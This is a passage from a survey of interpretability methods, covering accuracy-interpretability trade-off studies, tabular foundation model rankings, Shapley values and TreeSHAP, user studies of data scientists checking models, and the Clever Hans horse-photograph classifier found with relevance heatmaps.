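An undated copy of the leaderboard, Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, gives the tuned EBM a rating of 1,272 and XGBoost 1,375. It puts LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, about 160 points above the EBM. By the formula, XGBoost should beat the EBM on about 64% of tables and LightGBM should beat it on about 72%, so the EBM would still be the better choice on more than a quarter of tables, even against LightGBM.

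Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so it would treat LogitBoost's lead of 0.0002 over the GA2M on the readmission data as a full win. The rated EBM is also slightly harder to read than an ordinary one because it is an ensemble of EBMs with different settings. If the program averages their predicted probabilities, the result is no longer exactly a sum of curves on the log-odds scale.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with nine competitors on one large medical data set. In the main comparison, the EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, and CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, scored 0.8439. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as negligible, and by that standard the EBM was no worse than any competitor. As the title indicates, the choice of model mattered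 less than target leakage, which occurs when a feature already contains part of the answer.

The benchmarks also don't measure how much interpretable models help developers correct their data, a benefit Rudin has stressed, because they use the same finished table for every model. A team that can read its model may notice errors in the data and fix them before retraining, as the developers of the pneumonia model could when they discovered the zeros recorded for heart rate.

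### Studies that found a negative correlation

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) found in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning* that accuracy fell as interpretability rose. They predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and the introduction of temporary cycle lanes. For each type of model, they fitted a version with few parameters, one with many, and one whose settings they chose by cross-validation. They ranked the models for interpretability first by type, using an existing scale, and then by number of parameters.

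Obster and colleagues found that, among interpretable models, those ranked as easier to interpret made significantly worse predictions, but they found no such relationship among black boxes. This doesn't contradict Kruschel and colleagues, because a very small linear model can predict less accurately than a richer model that people can also read. That would produce the correlation even if the richer model matched every black box. A correlation between ranks also doesn't measure how much accuracy falls with each step up in interpretability. Obster and colleagues caution against generalising from one kind of data.

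*Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025) compares models that infer a reviewer's rating from the text of the review. Performance generally improved as interpretability fell, but not always, and in some cases an interpretable model was the better choice. This result depends on the study's own scoring scheme for interpretability. Text is also a harder test of additive models than most tables are, because interactions between words matter. For example, "good" counts in favour of a product unless "not" comes before it.

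### Tabular foundation models

Since 2025, the strongest competitors to additive models have been tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train once on a great many tables, mostly artificial ones. Given a new table, the network uses the rows with known answers as context to predict the others, usually without further training. Erickson and colleagues found in 2025 that these models did best on small data sets, while boosted trees remained strong contenders overall.

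By October 2026, foundation models had moved well ahead of boosted trees. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of the foundation models, reproduces that month's TabArena standings for 99 entries. Google's TabFM had a rating of 1,781, while tuned LightGBM was 25th with 1,411 and tuned XGBoost 36th with 1,359. The 370-point gap between TabFM and LightGBM implies an expected win rate of about 89% for TabFM. On the 109-entry leaderboard used in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the leading version of LimiX-2, another foundation model, had a rating of 1,998. These ratings are not comparable with the Codesota figures, since a rating depends on which other models are included. On BeyondArena, a wider collection of 142 data sets, TabFM led LightGBM by 124 points, for an expected win rate of 67%.

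The differences in actual scores are smaller. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores across 49 classification data sets of 0.854 for TabPFN, an early model of this kind, and 0.828 for XGBoost. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.047. *TabTune* (2025) reports that these models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees.

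Few of these comparisons include an additive model. Tuned boosted trees usually beat EBMs on TabArena, and foundation models now usually beat tuned boosted trees, so EBMs are probably further from the top than they were in 2025. Adding up average gaps from different benchmarks would not reliably show how much further. On the cardiovascular data, the EBM's 0.8430 was close to the 0.8440 of TabICL, an older foundation model. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a GPU.

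The EBM and the foundation models also disagreed about individuals more than their overall scores suggest. The EBM's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the boosted trees, but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models. Developers who switched between the EBM and a foundation model would get nearly the same overall score but a different list of people at high risk.

How much accuracy a simple model gives up varies greatly between data sets. In *Tabular Models Benchmark*, Kalelioğlu (2026) tested 13 models on 19 data sets for the analyst firm AIMultiple. On small data sets with only numeric features, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.937 for LimiX-2 and 0.886 for XGBoost. On the one large numeric data set with a yes-or-no outcome, which concerns electricity prices, LimiX-2 reached 0.996, XGBoost 0.970 and logistic regression 0.827. This pattern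 fits the argument from noise, since an AUC of 0.996 implies that the outcome depends very little on chance.

The electricity result warrants some caution. The records cover successive half-hours, and the benchmark assigned rows to training and test sets at random, so flexible models may have benefited from training on half-hours next to those in the test set. The benchmark also used default settings, which put boosted trees at a disadvantage. It included no additive models, such as an EBM, which might have recovered much of the accuracy that logistic regression lost.

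Some researchers are trying to make the foundation models themselves easier to inspect. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last stage of such a model with a weighted average. If $y_i$ is the known answer for training case $i$, the prediction for a new case $x$ is

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i.$$

The weights depend on the network's measure of similarity between the two cases, and a developer can see which past patients contributed most to a prediction. On 55 data sets, the altered model performed about as well as existing foundation models. But the earlier stages, which determine what counts as similar, are as opaque as before. The explanation is also local, so a single list of similar patients would not reveal a pattern like the one for asthma.

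*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) comes closer to a global explanation. Its method first fits one linear rule for the whole table to the foundation model's predictions. For each new case, it then fits a second linear rule to correct what the first rule misses among similar rows. Developers can read the shared rule once, but they would still have to check how far the corrections depart from it.

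*Selecting Feature Interactions* instead uses a foundation model only as a guide for building a GAM. Its method, TabDistill, finds interactions that the foundation model relies on and adds them to the GAM, which developers then read in the usual way. TabDistill can find interactions among three or more features, while FAST, the usual method, considers only pairs. This helps with the failure described earlier, in which no pair was informative, but the problem of the 15,180 triples returns if many of them matter.

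### What people understand

All these studies judge whether a model is interpretable by its form. Bell and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, instead tested people on models for two real public policy problems. They measured whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked them how well they thought they understood the model.

Bell and colleagues found that people could understand black-box models about as well as the supposedly interpretable ones. They suggest this is because interpretable models also have weaknesses as explanations, and because extra information can confuse people and make them do worse on the tests. Their results support neither the usual trade-off between accuracy and interpretability nor the view that interpretable models are always easier to understand.

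*Research paper published in IJIM*, a notice from Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg, summarises another experiment with users. Algorithms fell into three groups by how well people could understand them, rather than along a smooth curve, and the groups differed somewhat in performance. The researchers conclude that simple mathematics doesn't necessarily make an algorithm easy for users to understand.

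These findings concern how well people understand a model when they use it, but developers need more than that. Someone can name a model's most important feature and still miss a dangerous pattern in a minor one. Before relying on an additive model, a team could ask a colleague to work out from the curves how adding an asthma diagnosis to a healthy patient's record changes the predicted risk. With the pneumonia model, the colleague would have to remember to read the disease-count curve as well.

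## Tree ensembles: feature importance and how data scientists read it

Boosted trees such as XGBoost and LightGBM usually score somewhat higher than additive models, but they have no curves to read, so developers compute a summary instead, most commonly a bar chart that ranks features by importance. This chart can be correct and still omit what developers most need to know about the model. Experiments also suggest that data scientists often overlook faults even when more detailed charts show them.

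### Too many trees to read

A single small tree is easy to follow. Each split tests one feature, and the results lead to a leaf, which holds the prediction. An ensemble adds up the predictions of many trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained an ensemble to predict deaths among 14,407 Americans over about twenty years. It had 6,765 trees, each with up to four levels of splits and so up to 16 leaves, for a total of at most 108,240 leaves.

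A reader who spent a minute on each tree would need about 113 hours and would still learn little. Each boosted tree corrects the ones before it, so a tree that lowers the predicted risk for older men may only be offsetting earlier trees that raised it too much. The program also cannot merge these trees into curves or heat maps, as it does for an explainable boosting machine, because a tree with four levels can combine four features, such as age, sex, blood pressure and weight.

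### Split gain

Most programs for boosted trees can report a score called gain for each feature. A feature's gain is the total reduction in training error from all the splits on that feature, across all the trees.

Gain favours features with many different values. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 patients includes a unique record number for each patient and a yes/no feature, both unrelated to the outcome. The program can split on the yes/no feature in only one way, but it can split on the record number in 999 places, and it picks whichever split fits the training data best. The best of 999 chance results will nearly always look better than a single one, so the record number receives more splits and more gain.

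Gain also depends on the order of the splits. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with a tiny model of disease risk whose only features are fever and cough. This AND model outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everybody else, so the symptoms play identical roles. Suppose that each symptom is present in half of all patients, independently of the other. If the tree splits on fever first, that split reduces the mean squared error from 1,200 to 800, and the split on cough then reduces it to 0. Fever therefore gets a gain of 400, while cough gets 800.

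In a changed version of the model, a cough adds 10 to the output, whether or not the patient has a fever. Cough now matters more, and a program that always makes the best available split will start with it. But the gain of cough falls from 800 to 625, while the gain of fever doubles to 800. A developer who compared the two models by gain would conclude that cough had become less important.

The model-agnostic method from the opening section, which shuffles each feature and measures the loss of accuracy, ranks the symptoms correctly here. But it too gives only one number per feature for the whole data set, which doesn't show which patients' predictions the feature affects or in which direction.

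### Shapley values and TreeSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they divide one prediction among the features. Let $f_x(S)$ be the model's average output when only the features in the set $S$ are known for patient $x$. With $M$ features in the full set $N$, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f_x(S\cup\{i\}) - f_x(S)\big].$$

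The term in brackets is the change in the average output when feature $i$ becomes known. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could become known.

In the original AND model, the average output for a patient with both symptoms is 20 when neither symptom is known, 40 when only one is known and 80 when both are. If fever is revealed first, it receives 20 and cough receives 40. If cough is revealed first, the amounts are reversed. Each symptom therefore receives an average of 30, and together they account for the whole rise from 20 to 80.

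The Shapley values for a prediction always add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. They are also consistent, meaning that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more regardless of which other features are known, that feature's value cannot fall. In the altered model, the same patient gets 35 for cough and 30 for fever. Lundberg and colleagues point out that among methods that divide a prediction into a sum, only Shapley values have both properties and give zero to features that have no effect.

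The obstacle is the number of subsets. The 79 features in the mortality data have $2^{79}$ subsets, or about $6\times10^{23}$. Model-agnostic programs estimate the sum from a sample of subsets, which is slow and leaves random error. TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of the trees:

1. The ensemble's output is a sum over trees, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. The program can therefore handle one tree at a time.
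2. Within a tree, it follows the patient's own branch wherever the feature is known. Where the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way.
3. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect how much weight reaches that leaf. A path with four splits involves at most four features, so at most 16 combinations of known and unknown matter there. The program doesn't even list these, because it can keep running totals for each subset size as it moves down the tree and convert them into credit at the leaves.

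For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, and $M$ features, the computation per prediction falls from the order of $TLM2^M$ to $TLD^2$. In the 2018 tests, explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. On a data set of kidney patients, Lundberg and colleagues estimate that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to reach low error. The method depends on each split using a single feature. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, note that programs can only approximate these values for deep neural networks.

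TreeSHAP computes the sum exactly, but the averages in step 2 are estimates and can be inaccurate when features are correlated. Suppose fever and cough are each still present in half of patients but now occur together in 40%. For a patient with both, an AND tree that splits on fever first gives fever 36 and cough 12. An AND tree that splits on cough first gives fever 12 and cough 36, although the two trees make the same prediction for every patient. Lundberg and colleagues' software has another setting, which treats the features as independent and gives each symptom 24 in both trees. Some of these differences may cancel out in a large ensemble, but a developer comparing correlated features should at least check whether the ranking stays the same under both settings.

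Shapley values also do not correct overfitting. If a model has learned chance patterns in the record numbers, a faithful attribution will assign importance to the record number.

### Two models with the same bar chart

Shapley values are local explanations. To get a global one, developers compute them for every row of the data, average the absolute Shapley values for each feature, and plot the averages as bars. These averages don't show whether a feature raises or lowers predictions, or how much its effect varies between rows.

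Unlike the AND model, a SUM model adds 40 for fever and 40 for cough. The symptoms are again independent, and each occurs in half of patients.

| Patient | AND: output | AND: fever, cough | SUM: output | SUM: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 80 | +30, +30 | 80 | +20, +20 |
| Fever only | 0 | +10, −30 | 40 | +20, −20 |
| Cough only | 0 | −30, +10 | 40 | −20, +20 |
| Neither | 0 | −10, −10 | 0 | −20, −20 |

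In the AND model, the sizes of the fever values are 30, 10, 30 and 10, which average 20. In the SUM model, they are all 20. The same holds for cough, so each model's chart has two bars of length 20. Yet a patient with only a fever has a predicted risk of 0 in the AND model and 40 in the SUM model.

A scatter plot with fever on the horizontal axis, its Shapley value on the vertical axis and one dot per patient shows the difference. In the SUM model, every patient with a fever lies at +20 and every patient without one at −20. In the AND model, patients with a fever lie at +30 or +10, and those without one at −30 or −10. This vertical spread means that the effect of fever depends on something else. Colouring the dots by cough shows that all the dots at +30 and −30 are patients with a cough.

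SHAP interaction values also measure the interaction directly, by splitting each attribution into a main effect and a share for every pair of features. In the AND model, the main effects are +20 and −20, the same as in the SUM model, but the pair adds or subtracts another 20, split between the two symptoms. In the SUM model, the pair contributes nothing.

None of these numbers predicts how the output would change if a feature changed. In the AND model, a patient with both symptoms gets +30 for fever, but the output would fall by 80 if the fever disappeared.

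### Rare effects and faulty data in hospitals

Lundberg and colleagues applied these charts to three medical data sets. In the mortality data, the model predicts the log-hazard, the logarithm of a person's rate of dying. Blood protein ranked low in the bar chart. In a summary plot, which shows one dot per person for each feature, it had a long tail to the right because it greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people with high blood protein.

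Averaging easily hides large effects that are rare. Suppose a condition adds 2 to the log-hazard of the one person in 200 who has it, multiplying that person's rate of dying by more than seven. The condition's mean absolute contribution is only about 0.02, so it ranks below a feature that shifts everyone's prediction by 0.05.

The scatter plots also showed interactions. A systolic blood pressure of 180 added between 0.2 and 0.6 to the log-hazard. Age explained most of that spread, because the model associated high blood pressure with more added risk in younger people. The plot reproduced a known rise in risk between systolic pressures of 120 and 140.

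The best evidence that these charts can expose faults comes from a model that predicts how long surgical procedures take. The data covered 147,000 procedures at two hospitals, with 2,185 features. Lundberg and colleagues trained the model on one year of data and ran it on the next three years to simulate deployment. They used Shapley values to divide the model's error, rather than its predictions, among the features. A feature with a negative value reduces the error, and one with a positive value increases it.

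They first introduced a deliberate fault by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 two thirds of the way through the data. The fault was not noticeable in the model's overall error because few procedures took place in those rooms. But the values for room 6 changed from negative to positive when the swap began.

Two other faults were real, and the researchers had not known about them. A spike in the error for general anaesthesia led them back to the hospital's records, where a broken link had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, improved the model's predictions at the start but made them worse by the end, because new equipment and staffing changes had made the procedure for it much shorter.

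The case of the swapped rooms is weaker evidence than the other two, because the researchers knew which of the 2,185 features to plot. The method also needs the true outcomes, which are known only after the procedures. A team can still use it before release by holding back the most recent months of its data and replaying them. But the method will not catch a pattern that reduces the error on the collected data, such as the asthma pattern or the scanner mark.

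### Are the rankings stable?

A feature ranking is of little use if it changes whenever the developers collect slightly different data. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, trained models on repeated random resamples of 25 data sets and compared the feature rankings. For both boosted trees and random forests, Shapley values gave more consistent rankings across resamples than split gain did. When the models were highly accurate, however, coefficient size in a plain logistic regression gave the most stable ranking.

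Stability is easier to measure than faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, because a method could return the same wrong ranking every time. Lundberg and colleagues compared linear models with boosted trees on artificial outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index, and varied how curved the effect of body mass index was. As the curvature grew, the linear model gave more weight to irrelevant features that tracked the curve, while the boosted trees kept to the correct two. A linear model may therefore give a worse account of the data than a tree ensemble with attributions, even if a person can read the linear model completely. An additive model with curves might not have this weakness, but the experiment did not include one.

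### What data scientists noticed

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues showed the AND tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley calculation. But these people could see the tree, while developers face the reverse task of working out what an unseen model does from its attributions.

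*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested that task with 11 data scientists and machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each received a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used the charts of an additive model, and five used Shapley charts of a LightGBM model with nearly the same accuracy. The researchers had built into the exercise six problems based on interviews about everyday work.

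| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employment | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, for a model to be used today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few errors shown to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

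The top four rows list faults in the data. Participants caught these in only 11 of 44 opportunities, even though the researchers asked about the affected features, for instance how age related to income, and counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a success. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

The false ages were visible in the charts. The model had learned that people aged 38 earn more, and the age plot had a spike at 38. One participant remarked on the spike, admitted not knowing the reason for it, and concluded that it "makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test on the same faulty data, found the same pattern and took that as confirmation. In both cases the explanation described the model accurately, but the participant treated it as evidence that the model was right.

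Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Some saw the real charts, and others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for release as the other participants did. About two thirds of all participants gave a favourable rating. Many relied on the accuracy figures and their own experience, and some made up reasons for what they saw. One participant, for example, approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people because they might have inherited money.

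People read the additive model's charts more accurately than the Shapley charts, and with less effort. Caruana, who helped develop boosted additive models, was one of the researchers, but the team had registered its comparisons in advance. Shapley charts may be harder to read partly because their numbers lack an obvious meaning. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) makes this complaint about a chart that breaks a predicted risk of 4 into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2. It argues that users have a black-box explanation of a black-box prediction unless they know why those numbers are right and why it makes sense to add them. The result for these two tools may not extend to others, since Bell and colleagues found no such advantage in their experiment.

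Neither of Kaur's studies included a group without charts, so they cannot show that the charts made people worse at finding faults or created their confidence. In the smaller study, average trust in the tools rose only from 3.7 to 3.9 with use, so participants may have had much of that trust before they started. Several participants said they trusted the tools because so many other people used them.

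### More than one ranking

For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers who had already used such tools. All ten used the bar chart of mean absolute attributions to check a model, choose features for closer study or explain the model to others. Several knew that the chart could hide rare effects.

Seven of them returned for a longer session. They first saw the usual bar chart, together with scatter and summary plots, and then saw three more rankings:

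- The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest attribution.
- The typical range leaves out the top and bottom 5% of attributions.
- The frequency in the top three is the share of people for whom the feature is among the three with the largest attributions.

The range would have distinguished the two symptom models, since the fever values run from −30 to +30 in the AND model and from −20 to +20 in the SUM model. In a model of the census data, capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range, because of a few extreme cases. Capital gain ranked third by the mean but was among the top three features for only 20% of people, while weekly working hours had a much lower mean but was among the top three for 34%.

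Five of the seven participants looked for features whose position differed between the rankings and used these as starting points for investigation. One, working with a mortality model, followed up the frequency ranking and found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and probably reflected missing or mistyped values. The participants also became less sure that they understood the model.

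All of these details were in the scatter and summary plots from the beginning, but participants had concentrated on the few features at the top of the bar chart. The extra rankings seem to have helped by giving them a reason to look further. This is weak evidence about fault-finding, though, because Okeson and colleagues planted no errors to score participants against. Every participant also saw the standard chart first, so some discoveries may have come simply from a second look. Participants worried about the extra time, and one said it would be easy to skip the other rankings under deadline pressure.

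### Checking a model with the charts

The charts were most useful for validation in the hospital study, where the researchers plotted error. A feature that starts to increase the error needs investigating, however sensible its effect on predictions may seem. In Kaur's study, participants had to judge whether a pattern was plausible, and people can usually think of a reason why a pattern might be true. Neither study tested it, but developers could guard against this by writing down the expected shape of each important curve before they see it. Someone who had drawn income rising smoothly through the thirties would then have to explain a spike at age 38.

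Many teams use the charts as a plausibility check. *Supporting long-term condition management* describes sessions in which data scientists and clinicians discussed Shapley plots of an XGBoost model that predicts death within 12 months. They decided that its workings seemed biologically plausible and that it had no obvious biases. Clinicians know far more about their patients than Kaur's participants knew about the 1994 census, so they may well catch more faults. But a lack of objections is informative only if the group would have noticed a fault. A team could test this by adding a known fault to a copy of the model and showing the copy's charts to the same reviewers, much as researchers have done with image models.

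## Horse photographs: a classifier that relied on a source tag

The features of an image model are pixels, which lack the readable names that features have in a tabular model. A bar chart of pixel importance would tell developers very little, because the object may appear anywhere in the picture. Developers usually explain one picture at a time with a heatmap, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the output. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) grouped the heatmaps of many pictures to find out how a model recognises a whole class of objects. One of their models recognised some horses by a line of text in the corner of the photograph.

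### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 images for recognising 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches of a picture, summarises them as a long list of numbers and gives each number a weight. The other was a deep neural network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, before the researchers adapted it to the 20 classes.

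The benchmark scores each class by average precision. For the horse class, the model ranks all the test images by how strongly it predicts a horse. At each image that actually contains a horse, the benchmark calculates the share of images from the top of the ranking down to that point that contain one. The score is roughly the average of these shares. A model that ranks every horse image above all the others scores 100%.

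| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% |
| Average of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

Based on these scores, a developer would look for problems with the birds first and leave the horses unchecked. The two models' heatmaps for horses were very different. The network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider. In some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a small copyright notice from an online picture collection. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, in both the training and test sets, so using the tag improved the classifier's score on the held-out test. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the tags had gone undetected for almost a decade.

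They suggest two reasons why only the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag. It summarises eight regions of each picture separately, which makes it easy to give weight to something that always appears in the same corner. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, whose categories include zebras and sorrel horses, so it mainly had to adapt what it had learned to the new classes.

The researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reacting to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. In machine learning, the term describes a model that gets correct answers by relying on an unintended cue, as model B did with the scanner mark.

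### Dividing an output among pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a model-specific method. A neural network calculates its output in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the total on, usually only if it is positive. Relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed.

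Let $a_i$ be the value that neuron $i$ sends to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $w_{ij}$ the weight on that connection. The contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and neuron $i$ receives the relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

A neuron with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and 1 outputs $1\times3 + 2\times1 = 5$. If this is also the network's output, the method gives 3 to the first input and 2 to the second. If the neuron is in the middle of a network and receives a relevance of 10 from the layer above, it passes 6 to the first input and 4 to the second. Ignoring any constants that neurons add, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of all the pixels add up to the network's output.

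An older technique, sensitivity analysis, measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. For the same neuron, it gives the weights, 3 and 1. In a network that played the video game Breakout, relevance maps marked the ball itself, while sensitivity maps were strongest around the ball, where moving it would have changed the output most.

Relevance can be divided in more than one way and still add up to the output. Suppose the neuron has a third input that contributes −4, so the output is 1. The simple rule now gives the inputs 3, 2 and −4. For their neural network, the researchers used a rule that divides twice the relevance among the positive contributions and subtracts the original amount across the negative ones. It gives 1.2, 0.8 and −1, which also add up to 1 but would produce a fainter heatmap. For the Fisher vector classifier, they needed another rule, which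 spreads relevance evenly over each patch and so produces coarser heatmaps. Because a heatmap depends partly on these choices, developers should treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the model.

### From many heatmaps to a few strategies

Someone who happens to open a picture with a tag will see the problem in its heatmap. But a person can't inspect thousands of heatmaps carefully, and may not notice that an odd one belongs to a group. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to do the sorting:

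1. The program computes a heatmap for every picture of one class.
2. It shrinks each heatmap to the same small grid, 20 by 20 cells in the experiments, and adds up the relevance within each cell.
3. It links each heatmap to the few others that are most similar. The result is a graph, or network of links, in which $w_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they do not.
4. From the table of links, $W$, it forms the matrix $L = D - W$, where $D$ lists the number of links that each heatmap has, and calculates the eigenvalues of $L$. These are numbers that describe how well connected the graph is.
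5. It uses the eigenvalues to estimate how many groups there are, and assigns each heatmap to one.
6. A person looks at examples from each group and decides what the pictures have in common.

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Take four heatmaps that form two pairs, with a link of strength 1 within each pair and no link between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, they become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the wide gap after the second still indicates two groups. (The researchers used a rescaled version of $L$ so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

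For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The researchers identified four strategies:

- recognising a horse and rider
- recognising a source tag in a tall picture
- recognising hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- recognising a source tag in a wide picture

The source tag accounts for two of the four groups, presumably because it covers a different part of the shrunken heatmap in tall pictures than in wide ones. A developer would count these two groups as one strategy, which is a reason to have a person look at the groups before drawing conclusions from how many there are.

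The program has to sort heatmaps rather than photographs. The tag takes up so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the heatmap of a model that relies on it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the program on the horse photographs, it found one connected group, arranged by colour and type of scene. The network's horse heatmaps also formed a single group.

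Each heatmap is a local explanation, but sorting the heatmaps into groups gives a global explanation of how the model handles the class. Averaging them also gives a global explanation, and here the average did show strong relevance in the bottom left corner. But grouping keeps together pictures for which the model uses a rare strategy, while averaging can hide that strategy, just as the mean Shapley value hid rare effects in the mortality model.

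Researchers have done the same with other kinds of data. Cherepanov and colleagues first drew heatmaps over the bytes of single packets of network traffic, and later combined explanations across subsets of packets to study a classifier's strategy for each application. They stress that specialists in network traffic have to judge whether the strategy makes sense.

### Tests on altered photographs

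To check whether the tag was responsible, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The classifier found no horse in a composite picture of a sports car on a green meadow, but it detected one when they added the tag. These contrastive tests provide much stronger evidence than a heatmap because they change only the suspected cause.

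Each edit shows the effect on only one picture. The researchers also compared horse pictures with and without a tag across the whole benchmark. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in the tagged pictures than in the untagged ones, but the tag made little difference to the network.

The same kind of comparison was misleading for hurdles. According to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier relied on hurdles, but both models recognised horses more reliably in pictures that contained them. The network's heatmaps marked the horse and the rider's knees. Pictures of jumping horses tend to be taken from the front, and the network seems to have recognised horses easily from that angle. A developer who had only the stratified scores might have tried to fix a fault the network didn't have.

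### Padding around aeroplanes

The aeroplane result is a better test of SpRAy than the horse result, because the researchers had already found the horse photographs' source tag by examining heatmaps by hand. They had also inspected the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with aeroplanes, but SpRAy found unusually distinct groups in that class. In one small group, relevance was concentrated along the top and bottom edges of the pictures.

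The cause was a routine step in preparing the data. The network accepts only square pictures, so a program filled the empty space above and below wide photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this usually produced smooth blue bands, which the network had learned to associate with aeroplanes.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by making the pictures square in five other ways. All five lowered the network's average aeroplane score for pictures of aeroplanes. Random noise around the edges lowered it most, while a plain sky-blue border lowered it less than cropping or a border of a random colour. The blue border also raised the aeroplane score of pictures without aeroplanes. This effect was stronger for about 3,800 wide pictures, padded at the top and bottom, than for about 900 tall ones, padded at the sides.

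Most of the network's relevance for this class was still on the aeroplanes themselves, so the padding was a secondary cue. The researchers warn that the network might still report many false aeroplanes if it were connected to a camera pointed at the sky. They did not test this, but they did measure changes in the network's output.

### Patterns that do not form a group

SpRAy finds strategies that differ clearly. In artificial data with four groups, the gap in the eigenvalues disappeared when the groups overlapped heavily. A strategy that a model uses for nearly every picture is also hard to detect, because there is little to separate it from. For example, the Fisher vector classifier recognised almost all boats by the water around them. It treated boats as evidence against the class when they blocked the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. Yet the boat heatmaps formed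 only one or two weakly separated groups. The same model's reliance on plain sky in aeroplane pictures was barely visible in the eigenvalues.

If every horse picture had carried the tag in the same place, SpRAy might have produced a single group and no sign of a problem, even though a developer would have noticed the tag by opening almost any heatmap. It therefore makes sense to look at the average heatmap and a few random examples as well as the groups.

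A heatmap also shows which pixels are relevant but not what the model responds to in them. If relevance falls on a horse's legs, the model may be using their shape, their colour or the grass behind them. Heatmaps from two such strategies would fall into the same group. Heatmaps for a logo whose position varied between pictures could be scattered over many groups.

### Models trained without labels

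Many developers now train only a small classifier on top of a foundation model, which has learned from a huge collection of images without category labels. Any unintended cue in the foundation model can then reach every classifier that uses it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) applies BiLRP, an existing extension of relevance propagation, to such models.

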